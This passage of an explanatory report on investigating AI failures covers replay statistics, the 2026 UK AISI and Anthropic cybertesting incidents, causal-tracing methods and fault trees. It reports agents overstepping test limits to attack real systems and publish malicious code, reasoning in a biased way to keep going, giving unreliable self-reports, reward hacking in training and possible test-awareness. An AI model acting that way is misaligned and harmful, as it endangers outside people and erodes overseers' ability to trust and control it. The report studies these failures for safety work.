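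Statisticians call this size bias, and it also appears in surveys. If a school has one class of 90 pupils and ten classes of one, the average class has about nine pupils. But 90 of the 100 pupils are in the big class, so if every pupil is asked how big their class is, the average answer is about 81.

The formula also equals E[p] + Var(p) ÷ E[p], where Var(p) is the variance of the query risks. Unless every request has the same risk, the variance is positive, and failing requests are riskier on average than requests overall. With greedy decoding, where each query risk is either 0 or 1, the formula gives 1.

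A harmful answer is therefore evidence that this request is one of the risky ones, if there are any, but it doesn't help establish whether there are, because the average would be ten harmful answers a month whether the risk was spread evenly or concentrated in a few requests. The developer needs other evidence that the risk is concentrated, such as Jones and colleagues' finding that a few queries often account for much of it. If the developer thinks the mixture in the table and an even spread are equally likely, the chance that the failing request is a risky one is 45%, half what it would be if the mixture were certain.

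### Sending the request again

With little compute, the developer can find out more by giving the model exactly the same input 20 times and counting the harmful answers. A request with a query risk of 45% will produce nine harmful answers on average, and none only about 1 time in 156,000. An ordinary request will produce none 499,999 times in 500,000.

If all 20 answers are harmless, the chance that the request is a risky one falls from 90% to about 1 in 17,000. If even one is harmful, the request is almost certainly risky. Even a developer who began with only a 1% suspicion that the assistant had risky requests of this kind should be more than 99% sure after seeing a repeat, because the chance of one within 20 tries would be only 1 in 50,000 if the risk were spread evenly.

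The replays need fresh random seeds. In a serving mode built for exact repetition, reusing the original seed would reproduce the harmful answer all 20 times, whatever the query's risk of producing one.

Twenty replays work so well here because the example has no medium-risk requests. The next table covers a wider range of risks and shows the chance that a test finds nothing at each one.

| Query risk | No harmful answer in 20 replays | In 300 replays | In 3,000 replays |
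|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1 in 156,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 10% | 12% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1% | 82% | 5% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.9998% | 99.997% | 99.97% |

If replaying a request 20 times produces no harmful output, that is good evidence against a fault that recurs nearly every time. But a request with a 1% chance of producing a harmful output would usually pass the same test, even though it is 10,000 times as risky as the average request.

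A developer can often learn more from the same number of replays by running the model without its filter. In the earlier case, 1,000 oddly phrased requests a month each had a 10% chance of a harmful answer from the model. If the filter stops 90% of those answers, each request has a 1% chance of producing one that reaches the user. Twenty replays of the whole system then have an 82% chance of finding no harmful answers, while 20 replays of the model alone have an 88% chance of finding at least one. The developer can then check which ones the filter would have let through.

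The judge can also flag harmless answers by mistake. If it does this for 1 harmless answer in 100, a test of 20 replays has an 18% chance of at least one false flag even when every answer is harmless. A person should read every flagged answer before the developer announces that the fault has recurred.

The result affects what is worth fixing. If the newspaper's request is one of the 20 risky ones and they share a cause, removing that cause would cut the expected number of harmful answers from ten a month to one. If the request is ordinary, blocking it would prevent almost no harmful answers, and the developer would have to lower the risk of ordinary requests generally. A fault causes more harm only if similar requests keep arriving, and a replay can't show whether they will. It also can't show that the next user's version of the question is safe, because harmless rewording can change query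 risk by several orders of magnitude.

### When a replay misleads

A replay measures the risk of the input the developer uses, which may differ from what the model originally received. The original input may have included earlier messages in the conversation, notes saved about the user, or a document found by a search tool. If the logs kept only the last message, 20 harmless answers suggest that the message is safe by itself, but the harmful answer may have depended on the missing context.

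The developer may also have changed the system since the newspaper called. If so, a replay on the current version shows whether the fault is still there, but not whether it was there in March. The developer can test the March system only if it kept the old model, its instructions and its tools. Both tests are useful because the user wants to know what happened and the regulator wants to know whether it can happen again.

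The calculations above also assume that the replays are independent. Suppose that the assistant's web search returns a certain page on half of all days, and that the newspaper's request gets a harmful answer 90% of the time when it does and never otherwise. The query risk averaged over days is 45%. But if the developer runs all 20 replays in one afternoon, there is a 50% chance that every one will be harmless, because they all depend on the same search result. Spreading the replays over several days, or feeding in the recorded search result, would avoid this.

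It is even harder to tell whether harm will recur when the model acts as an agent, because it may take thousands of steps over several days, and websites and people respond to what it does. Investigators can't restore the outside world to its earlier state, and it would be wrong to expose the same people to a misbehaving agent again. They can restart the agent from a recorded point with simulated tools, but this measures only the risk from that point on. If 2% of runs reach a point from which 95% end in harm, restarting there gives a figure of 95%, while the risk of harm by that route over the whole task is only 1.9%.

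### An incident at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, investigated agents of this kind. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the limits of the test and took actions on the live internet against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 of these unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no evidence that any of them caused real-world harm.

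AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure everything the models could do, so the rates don't describe the models as the public receives them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions, which gives the following breakdown.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
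|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

These failures were far more common than one in a million, but the 8% average is misleading in the same way, because no model in the table had a rate close to it. By the size-bias formula, the model behind a failing run had an expected failure rate of (9 × 21% + 1 × 3%) ÷ 10, or about 19%. If the 10 failing runs had been drawn at random from the 122, Mythos 5 would have had nine or more of them only about 1 time in 3,000.

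That last figure overstates the evidence, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left material online that later agents found and reused, so one failure could make the next more likely. Counting actions instead of runs would overstate it further, since most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

A mistake in the challenge also contributed. In some runs, the instructions barred the agent from the network it needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with these instructions. This count is separate from the nine runs in the table. But UK AISI also found unsanctioned behavior in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

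### Replaying the worst run

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI researchers restarted this run from just before the model submitted the code. They started from a summary of the kind that an agent's software uses to replace its record when the record gets too long. Another program simulated realistic responses to the agent's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

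Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character during the incident, so the researchers tested whether better information would have stopped the model. They first removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating in various ways that the maintainer and the internet were real. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, and counted a run as continuing if the model attacked, tried to attack or prepared to attack.

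With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs. If its true rate of continuing from that point had been below 89%, the chance of that result would have been less than 5%. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%). The ban clearly helped, but it didn't reliably stop the model. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a ban would more often come from the user or the standing instructions than from a summary, and could have a different effect there.

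After about four clarifications on average, the model said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person, but it kept attacking at the same rate. Missing information is therefore a poor explanation for the attacks after that point. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect biased reasoning instead, and note that Anthropic's September investigation of other incidents also found Mythos 5's reasoning biased toward concluding that its targets were simulated.

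These results make bad luck an unlikely explanation for the model's persistence. But the researchers started from a point where the model had already chosen its target and was about to act, so the results don't show that the whole task had a risk near 100%. In the original runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of any kind only 21% of the time. Chance may well have played a large part in whether a run reached the point where the researchers started.

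To find out whether the fault extended beyond one run, the researchers also built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts at the challenge. They ran each scenario several times per model. The table shows the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test.

| Model | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
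| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Mythos 5's behavior in July was clearly not a one-off. But these rates come from scenarios that the researchers designed to resemble the incident, so they don't predict how often the behavior would occur in ordinary use. They are also averages, so they don't show whether the risk is concentrated in a few scenarios or spread across many. Opus 5's 1% is about five runs, which could be all five runs of one scenario or one run in each of five scenarios.

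A low rate isn't always reassuring either. When GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, the main reason in its written reasoning was practical obstacles, and less often that the attack would be wrong. So it might complete more attacks where attacking is easier. Most runs of Opus 4.8 ended early because the model ran out of room for its record, so its rate might have been higher in longer tests.

The model may also notice that a replay is simulated. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools' responses were made up, so it may have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may instead behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, while newer Anthropic models raised it much more often.

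This makes it hard to tell whether the fault will recur in Anthropic's newer models. Anthropic examined the incident with its own methods and, according to XenoSpectrum, also found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model it compared and that newer models showed far less of the behavior. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that they can't separate the effect of better training from that of greater awareness of being tested. More replays of the same kind wouldn't settle this, because they would only measure more precisely how the newer models behave when they may suspect a test.

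UK AISI has since changed its testing conditions. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter control of internet access and monitoring of tests while they run. These measures should make another attack less likely to reach anyone outside, even if a model is as likely to attack as it was in July.

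## How can the causes of one output be traced?

Resending the newspaper's request can show that it is risky, but not why. To find out why, a developer can read any reasoning the model wrote before answering, ask the model about its actions, replay the case with part of the input changed, examine the network's internal activity, or search the training data for a cause. In 2026, Anthropic used all of these methods on incidents in its own testing and withdrew its first explanation as a result.

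Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' computer systems. They are separate from the incident at UK AISI, which Anthropic assessed in October. In each exercise, the model had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's network. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. The filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's public products were off, as is usual in tests of what a model can do. The incidents involved seven runs, four by Claude Opus 4.7 and one each by Claude Mythos 5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and an unreleased research model.

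Anthropic found the first six of these runs by searching 141,006 runs, a rate of about 1 in 23,500. Most of the runs searched presumably never reached the open internet, so we can infer little from that rate about how a model behaves once it gets there.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its July account

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out on July 30, a week after the company began its search. It described the three incidents known at the time as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models do not behave as their developers intend. On this account, the models mostly attacked real systems because they believed everything they could reach was part of the exercise.

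The evidence for that belief was the reasoning the models write before each action. Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public code library, repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Early on, it wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the scene was staged. The July account also described it as somewhat encouraging that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped on its own after recognizing that its target was real.

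A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) already blamed the models' conduct as well as the open connection. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on the model's own statements. It had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which limited the first analysis. It now attributes the models' behavior to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a narrow task.

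If the models acted because of a false belief, correcting it should have stopped them, but if their reasoning was biased toward carrying on, better information might have made little difference.

### Reading the model's reasoning

The model's written reasoning is the obvious place to start, because it shows what the model was attending to and when. Opus 4.7 described its target in its reasoning as a real website with real users, so it is unlikely to have attacked because it believed everything was simulated. It had assumed that a real company was part of the exercise because the company shared a name with the fictional one and was reachable from the exercise network.

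But models don't write down everything that affects their actions, and the reason they give for an action may not be what caused it. Anthropic therefore checked whether the models would normally interpret the evidence the same way. The investigators took each result the model's commands had returned during the run, showed it on its own to a fresh copy of the same model, and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system.

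| | Mythos 5, whole run | Research model, while deciding whether the internet was real |
|---|---|---|
| Results that the model treated as signs of a real system during the run | 1% | 31% |
| Results that a fresh copy judged to be from a real system | 79% | 66% |

Part of Mythos 5's gap may arise because the question forced the fresh copies to decide, while the model at work did not have to. For 27% of the results, the working model's reasoning did not address the issue. This difference can't explain much of the research model's gap, because that model was deciding this exact question during its run and spent about 50,000 tokens on it. Its wrong conclusion was not a rare slip either, since it again decided that the internet was a simulation in 75% of the investigators' replays of that stretch of the run.

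Both models could recognize the evidence when they saw it by itself, so something else in the transcript seems to have kept them from recognizing it during the run. Reading the transcript isn't enough to identify what that was.

### Asking it questions

Investigators can also question the model about a finished run. They cut a copy of the transcript at some point, add a message as if a person had interrupted, and sample the reply. They can do this at every step of the run, because a question in one copy doesn't affect the others.

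Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, about 88% of its replies acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by step 250 and to almost nothing by step 1,400, when the model published the software. By then it had seen more evidence that the internet it was using was real, so the decline looks more like a growing attachment to the plan than a reasonable change of mind.

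These answers are unreliable evidence, though, because they change with the question. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of replies to an ordinary question and in 27% when the investigators described the reply as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. When it acknowledged some chance of harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. It then retracted the acknowledgment and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases, and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% at most.

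Opus 4.7 changed its answers in the other direction. In 75% of replies it said that it had permission to access the real company's system, but when the investigators asked who had given that permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. The second question may have made it consider something it had overlooked, or it may have been agreeing with what a pointed question seemed to imply. Either way, the model generates the reply after reading the transcript and the question, so the reply may be a guess about the earlier action instead of a report of what led to it.

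### Changing what the model sees

Editing the context and resampling can test what caused an output without relying on the model's own explanation. UK AISI did this in its replays with added clarifications. Anthropic's investigators changed one thing at a time in the transcript, ran the model many times from that point, and had another model grade whether the harmful action occurred. They then compared how often it occurred with how often it occurred in unedited replays.

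Anthropic used this method to test the July account of Mythos 5. Just before the model committed to its plan, the investigators added evidence that the systems were real, such as genuine security certificates. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the July account was right, such a large change in the model's stated view should have changed its behavior too.

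A blunter correction did work. When the investigators added a line stating that a particular host was live on the public internet and not an imitation, Mythos 5 never took its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model seems to have stopped only when the information was unambiguous.

Opus 4.7 responded to different changes. The table shows how often it interacted with the real company's system at all, and how often it did something more intrusive than reading.

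| Added to the transcript | Any interaction | More intrusive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% | 17% |
| A notice from the system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Giving Opus 4.7 more proof that the company was real made almost no difference, as we would expect of a model that already believed it was. Telling it that it lacked permission made a large difference. Although the two models had done similar things, a fix aimed at Opus 4.7's mistake about permission might not have corrected Mythos 5's interpretation of the evidence.

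The exercise's instructions did not limit where the models could look. The investigators tested the effect of this omission by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They placed the reminder at different distances from the step where Mythos 5 would act.

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| Last thing before the action | 90% |
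| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity makes it more likely to continue on the same course, and found the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. The run lasted almost 1,900 steps, so these results give little reassurance that the model would still follow an instruction given only at the start. Still, Anthropic now asks outside testers to state what is in scope and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").

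The lack of an acceptable way to give up also contributed. The research model began looking elsewhere after its assigned target shut down. The investigators replayed the run from that point with instructions that let the model end a broken task without penalty, and it did so within four turns every time. When they replayed it from a later point, where the model was debating whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns in only 40% of replays. In the fourth incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task, but the command for doing so was faulty.

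### Changing what the model writes

Investigators can also write the opening of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. Anthropic did this at the point where the research model had recognized a real company and stopped its attack. It then counted the replays in which the model backed off within ten actions.

| Change | Replays that backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| The company made to look fictitious | 0% |
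| Reasoning opens by stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning opens with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning opens by stating that the target is real | 100% |

The July account treated the research model's decision to stop as a sign that newer models might behave better. The first row suggests the decision was mostly luck, because the same model usually carried on when it was at the same point with the same evidence.

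Putting any words at all into the model's reasoning raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%, so the neutral opening is an important control, and the 100% should be compared with 14%. The 100% also applies only once the model has written that the target is real, and doesn't measure how often it would write this by itself. If the statement has the same effect when the model comes up with it, the model can't have done so in more than about 5.5% of the unedited replays, or it would have backed off more often. The model always acted on the conclusion when the investigators supplied it, so its difficulty was in reaching the conclusion.

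Anthropic doesn't know how long the attack would have gone on if the model hadn't stopped there. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If a model that carries on once tends to carry on again, it might never stop.

A more detailed version of this method cuts the reasoning after each sentence and resamples from every cut. Suppose the assistant in the newspaper's case had written three sentences of reasoning before its answer, and the developer found these (invented) rates:

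| Replay starts from | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 1 in a million |
| After "This person seems to work in the field." | 1 in 50,000 |
| After "I could explain it in general terms." | 1 in 40,000 |
| After "That wouldn't be much use, so I'll give the steps." | 1 in 3 |

The third sentence made the decisive change, raising the chance of harm by a factor of more than 10,000. Measuring the first two rates would take a great many samples, but measuring the last would take only a few dozen, so a developer can work backward from the answer until the rate drops sharply.

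Finding that sentence doesn't explain why the model wrote it. Deleting it may not help either, because the model might express the same thought in other words. To measure the thought's effect, the developer would have to keep resampling and discard every continuation in which the thought reappears. The model wrote all the text used in this method. If an investigator inserts a sentence instead, it may be one the model would almost never write, and what the model writes next could be equally unusual.

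### From a changed rate to the original run

All these experiments show how a factor changes the rate of an outcome from a given point, with the earlier transcript held fixed. But the developer usually wants to know whether the factor made the difference in the actual run. The limits that apply to mitigations also apply here, and they hold whatever coupling we assume.

The research model backed off in 5.5% of replays with the real company's name and in none with a fictitious one. If the second rate is zero, the model would not have originally stopped without signs that the company was real. But it saw the same signs in the 94.5% of replays where it carried on, so they don't explain why it stopped rather than continued.

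The notice that access was not permitted cut Opus 4.7's rate of interaction from 69% to 23%. Depending on the coupling, between two-thirds and all of the replays that interacted with the system without the notice would therefore have left it alone if the notice had been there.

The upper and lower limits are equal when every unedited replay has the same outcome. For example, Mythos 5 never stopped in replays without a reminder of the task's scope, and it stopped 90% of the time when one was placed last. So a reminder at such a point would have had about a 90% chance of stopping the original run, and this conclusion doesn't assume any coupling. It does require the replays to be faithful to the original, including the simulated responses and the grader's judgments.

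Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without evidence that the systems were real. The simplest explanation is that the evidence had no effect, but it could also have prevented some attacks and prompted as many others. Either way, the evidence would have been useless as a mitigation on average, and the experiment doesn't establish what effect it would have had in the original run.

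The starting point also matters. By the time Mythos 5 was about to publish the software, the transcript was full of the model's earlier misconduct, which may have made further misconduct more likely.

Investigators can also give the same transcript to a different model. When Mythos 5 resumed from the point where it had committed to its plan, it held back on the next step about 23% of the time. From the same point, Claude Opus 5 held back every time and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time. But on the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back. The result depends on the combination of model and situation, and a model that continues another's transcript is in a situation it might never have created.

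### Inspecting internal activity

A model might use information that it never writes down. Anthropic looked for signs of this in the model's activations with two tools. The first, a natural language autoencoder, turns a set of activations into a paragraph describing what they seem to represent. The second, the template lens, scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.

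Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the first tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. With the second tool, scores for words such as "perhaps" were slightly raised at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. Both results are consistent with the model being less sure than it sounded.

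Both tools provide weak evidence, as Anthropic acknowledges. The first can produce false descriptions, and the second gives scores only for single words. Some of the first tool's descriptions of Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions referred to "building a justification for continuing", which sounds like a hidden motive. But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the tool may only have been describing the text.

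Even an accurate description shows only that some information was present in the network. To show that the information affected the action, the investigators would have to alter the activity that carries it and see whether the action became more or less common. Anthropic's researchers also disagreed at times about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The edited replays avoid that question because they measure what the model does.

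### Running the task again from the start

Anthropic also built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, and ran models on them from the beginning to measure the risk over a whole task. An automated auditor simulated the outside world. Over 150 runs, it recorded how often a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person.

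The next table compares these results with the rates Järviniemi and colleagues found in the UK AISI's simulated scenarios, where only attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider counted.

| Model | Anthropic's exercises | UK AISI's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Mythos 5 is far ahead of the other models in both tests, but the results differ on how safe the newer models are, by a factor of 100 for Mythos 5.1. This is partly because the tests used different definitions of harm. Anthropic's auditor also actively tried to draw out bad behavior, so its rates are probably higher than a fixed set of exercises would give.

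The newer models are an improvement on Mythos 5, as Anthropic says, but they did no better in these exercises than two older models, Opus 4.6 (21%) and Opus 4.7 (22%). Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12%. Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than one step in a steady decline in the rate.

Because the exercises are simulations, they also cannot exactly reproduce the mistake that made the original incidents serious. In those incidents, the model concluded that its situation was fake in some way while it was acting on the real internet. In every exercise run where a model did severe harm, its reasoning reached the same conclusion, but in a simulation this was correct. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors.

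*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post, collects Anthropic's figures on the share of audits in which internal readouts connected a model's recognition of a test to a choice it made: 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this recognition changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction. Either direction is possible, as in UK AISI's replays.

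### Looking for a cause in training

If a developer could trace a harmful output to particular training examples, removing them might prevent similar outputs. The direct test would be to train the model again without each example, which is far too expensive. A standard shortcut, influence functions, estimates how much the log-probability of an output x would change if a training example z had slightly more weight:

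influence of z on x ≈ ∇log P(x) · H⁻¹ · ∇log P(z)

Here ∇log P(z) is the direction of parameter change that increases the example's probability fastest, and ∇log P(x) is the same for the output. H measures how much a change in each direction would worsen the model's fit to the rest of the training data. An example has a large influence if the changes that make it more probable also make the output more probable and worsen that fit only slightly.

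The method explains an output well only if a few training examples account for most of the influence on it. Suppose the assistant learned its dangerous material from 1,000 near-identical documents, each of which added 0.0046 to the log-probability of the harmful answer. Removing one would lower the answer's probability by less than half a percent, so none would look important. Removing all 1,000 would subtract 4.6 from the log-probability and make the answer about 100 times less likely. The estimate also assumes a small change in the training data, so adding up the influences may not predict the effect of removing many examples at once.

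Anthropic looked for kinds of behavior instead of single examples. It used a classifier to search Mythos 5's reinforcement learning for cases in which the model recognized a rule, argued its way around it and then broke it. These fell from 3.4% of training episodes early on to 2.0% late in training. If training had consistently rewarded this behavior, it should have become more common. The cases were also much milder than the incident. In the largest group, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for the violation.

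The closest match was rarer, occurring in about 1 in 4,000 episodes. In these, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts by saying that the website or program was simulated. Most of these cases came from a limited set of tasks, some of which were impossible to solve because they were built incorrectly. The excuse was accurate in training, and a model that has practiced mainly in simulations may tend to assume that it is in one. But this behavior also became less common during training, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of the bias in Mythos 5's run.

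Changing the training gives stronger evidence about causes than searching it. Some training tasks contain a legitimate obstacle and reward the model only for accepting it. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and one without, and released the version without them because employees found it much more usable. It later resumed Mythos 5's training from a midpoint with a wider range of these tasks, then scored the resulting model for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

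| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Midpoint of training | 5.2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |
| Continued with more of these tasks | 2.8 |

Anthropic now says leaving out the tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual behavior. The experiment supports this explanation of the model's general tendency, but it doesn't show that the retrained model would have refused to publish the software in the original run, which was much longer and took place on the real internet.

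In another experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that it could cheat at, to see whether learning to cheat would lead to other misconduct. In a simplified simulation of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, based on a real incident involving OpenAI's models, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did. This shows that training on flawed tasks can produce such behavior, but not that it did so in Mythos 5. Anthropic suspects that flaws its reviewers missed played some part.

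### Who has checked the findings?

Nearly all the evidence about these incidents comes from Anthropic, which built the models. The company has published a transcript of Mythos 5's run, so outsiders can judge Anthropic's interpretation of the model's reasoning. To repeat the experiments on internal activity or training, they would need access to the models and the training records.

Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks that the two sides can extend.

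In a METR review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of a broader report that Anthropic released in August. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Because the reviewers did not examine the transcripts or rerun the models, their review can't confirm or refute Anthropic's explanation of the incidents.

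## Which safeguard failed when several stood in the way?

The newspaper's answer reached the user because both safeguards failed. The model wrote it despite its fine-tuning, and the filter let it through. Either safeguard could have kept the answer from the user. But the developer can't tell from this which one to fix, or whether something else made both fail.

The answer occurred despite the filter, which had made it less likely. Saying the filter failed means only that it didn't catch this answer.

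### Drawing the combinations

Safety engineers often set out such combinations in a fault tree, a method that Bell Labs developed in the early 1960s for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and works down to the events that could bring it about. An AND gate joins events that must all occur, and an OR gate joins events of which any one is enough. With some invented detail about the filter, the assistant's tree looks like this:

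- A harmful answer reaches the user (AND)
  - The model writes a harmful answer: 1 in 100,000
  - The filter doesn't stop it (OR)
    - The filter judges the answer harmless: 9%
    - An overloaded server skips the filter: 1%

If the events are independent, the probabilities under an AND gate multiply, and two events under an OR gate, with probabilities a and b, combine to 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b). The filter therefore lets through about 10% of harmful answers (1 − 0.91 × 0.99), and about one request in a million ends in harm.

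A minimal cut set is a set of events that is just enough to cause the top event. This tree has two: a harmful answer that the filter misjudges, and a harmful answer sent when the server skips the filter. A safer model helps in both cases, but a more accurate filter doesn't help when the server skips it.

A skipped filter doesn't always make a difference, though. Suppose the logs show that the server skipped the filter in the newspaper's case. The developer can then run the filter on the stored answer. If the filter classifies it as harmless, the answer would have reached the user anyway, and preventing the overload wouldn't have helped.

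### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

The one-in-a-million figure depends on the filter missing 10% of the harmful answers that the fine-tuned model writes. But the developer may have measured that rate on the untreated model. Suppose the untreated model writes 9,000 plainly harmful answers a month and 1,000 that disguise the dangerous content, for example as fiction. The filter catches nearly all the plain ones but misses most of the disguised ones. Fine-tuning then removes all the plain ones and 900 of the 1,000 disguised ones.

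| Harmful answers per month | Plain | Disguised | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model writes | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Filter misses | 200 | 800 | 1,000 (10%) |
| Fine-tuned model writes | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Filter misses | 0 | 80 | 80 (80%) |

Harmful answers now reach users 8 times in a million, or 80 times a month instead of the expected 10. Neither safeguard has become worse at its job. The fine-tuning removed the answers that the filter was good at catching, so only the hard ones are left. The correct calculation is

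P(harm reaches the user) = P(model writes a harmful answer) × P(filter misses it, given that this model wrote it)

and the developer can get the last term only by testing the filter on harmful answers from the fine-tuned model.

The filter's records can add to the false confidence. In the example, the filter blocks 20 harmful answers a month. A developer who sees those 20 and believes the filter catches 90% of harmful answers would estimate that about two got through, when 80 did.

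Adding a second filter may help less than expected. Suppose it has the same miss rates as the first for plain and for disguised answers, and that within each kind the two make their mistakes independently. Each misses 10% of the untreated model's harmful answers, so multiplying suggests that both miss 1%. In fact both miss 64% of the disguised answers (80% × 80%) and hardly any of the plain ones, which comes to 6.4% overall. On the fine-tuned model's answers, both miss 64%. In general, if m₁ and m₂ are the two filters' miss rates on a given kind of harmful answer, and E is the average over all the harmful answers,

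P(both miss) = E[m₁] × E[m₂] + Cov(m₁, m₂)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when both filters tend to miss the same kinds of harmful answer. It is negative when each filter tends to catch the kinds the other misses, and together they then let through fewer harmful answers than multiplying their miss rates predicts.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson found this kind of dependence in a 1986 experiment on ordinary software, in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. On a million test inputs, different versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some cases were hard for everyone.

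Different developers can also share a weak point. Ortutay, in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, reports that one of Meta's models hacked another company after a mistake in a cybersecurity test left the model with internet access. Irregular, the firm running the test, said this was the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Treating the two companies' incidents as independent failures would therefore count the same mistake twice.

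### Holes that line up

The psychologist James Reason compared a system's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice open, close and move, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. Reason separated active failures, which are mistakes by the people operating the system, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers create long beforehand. If a manager loosened the assistant's filter in January to reduce complaints, that would be a latent condition for the harmful answer in March.

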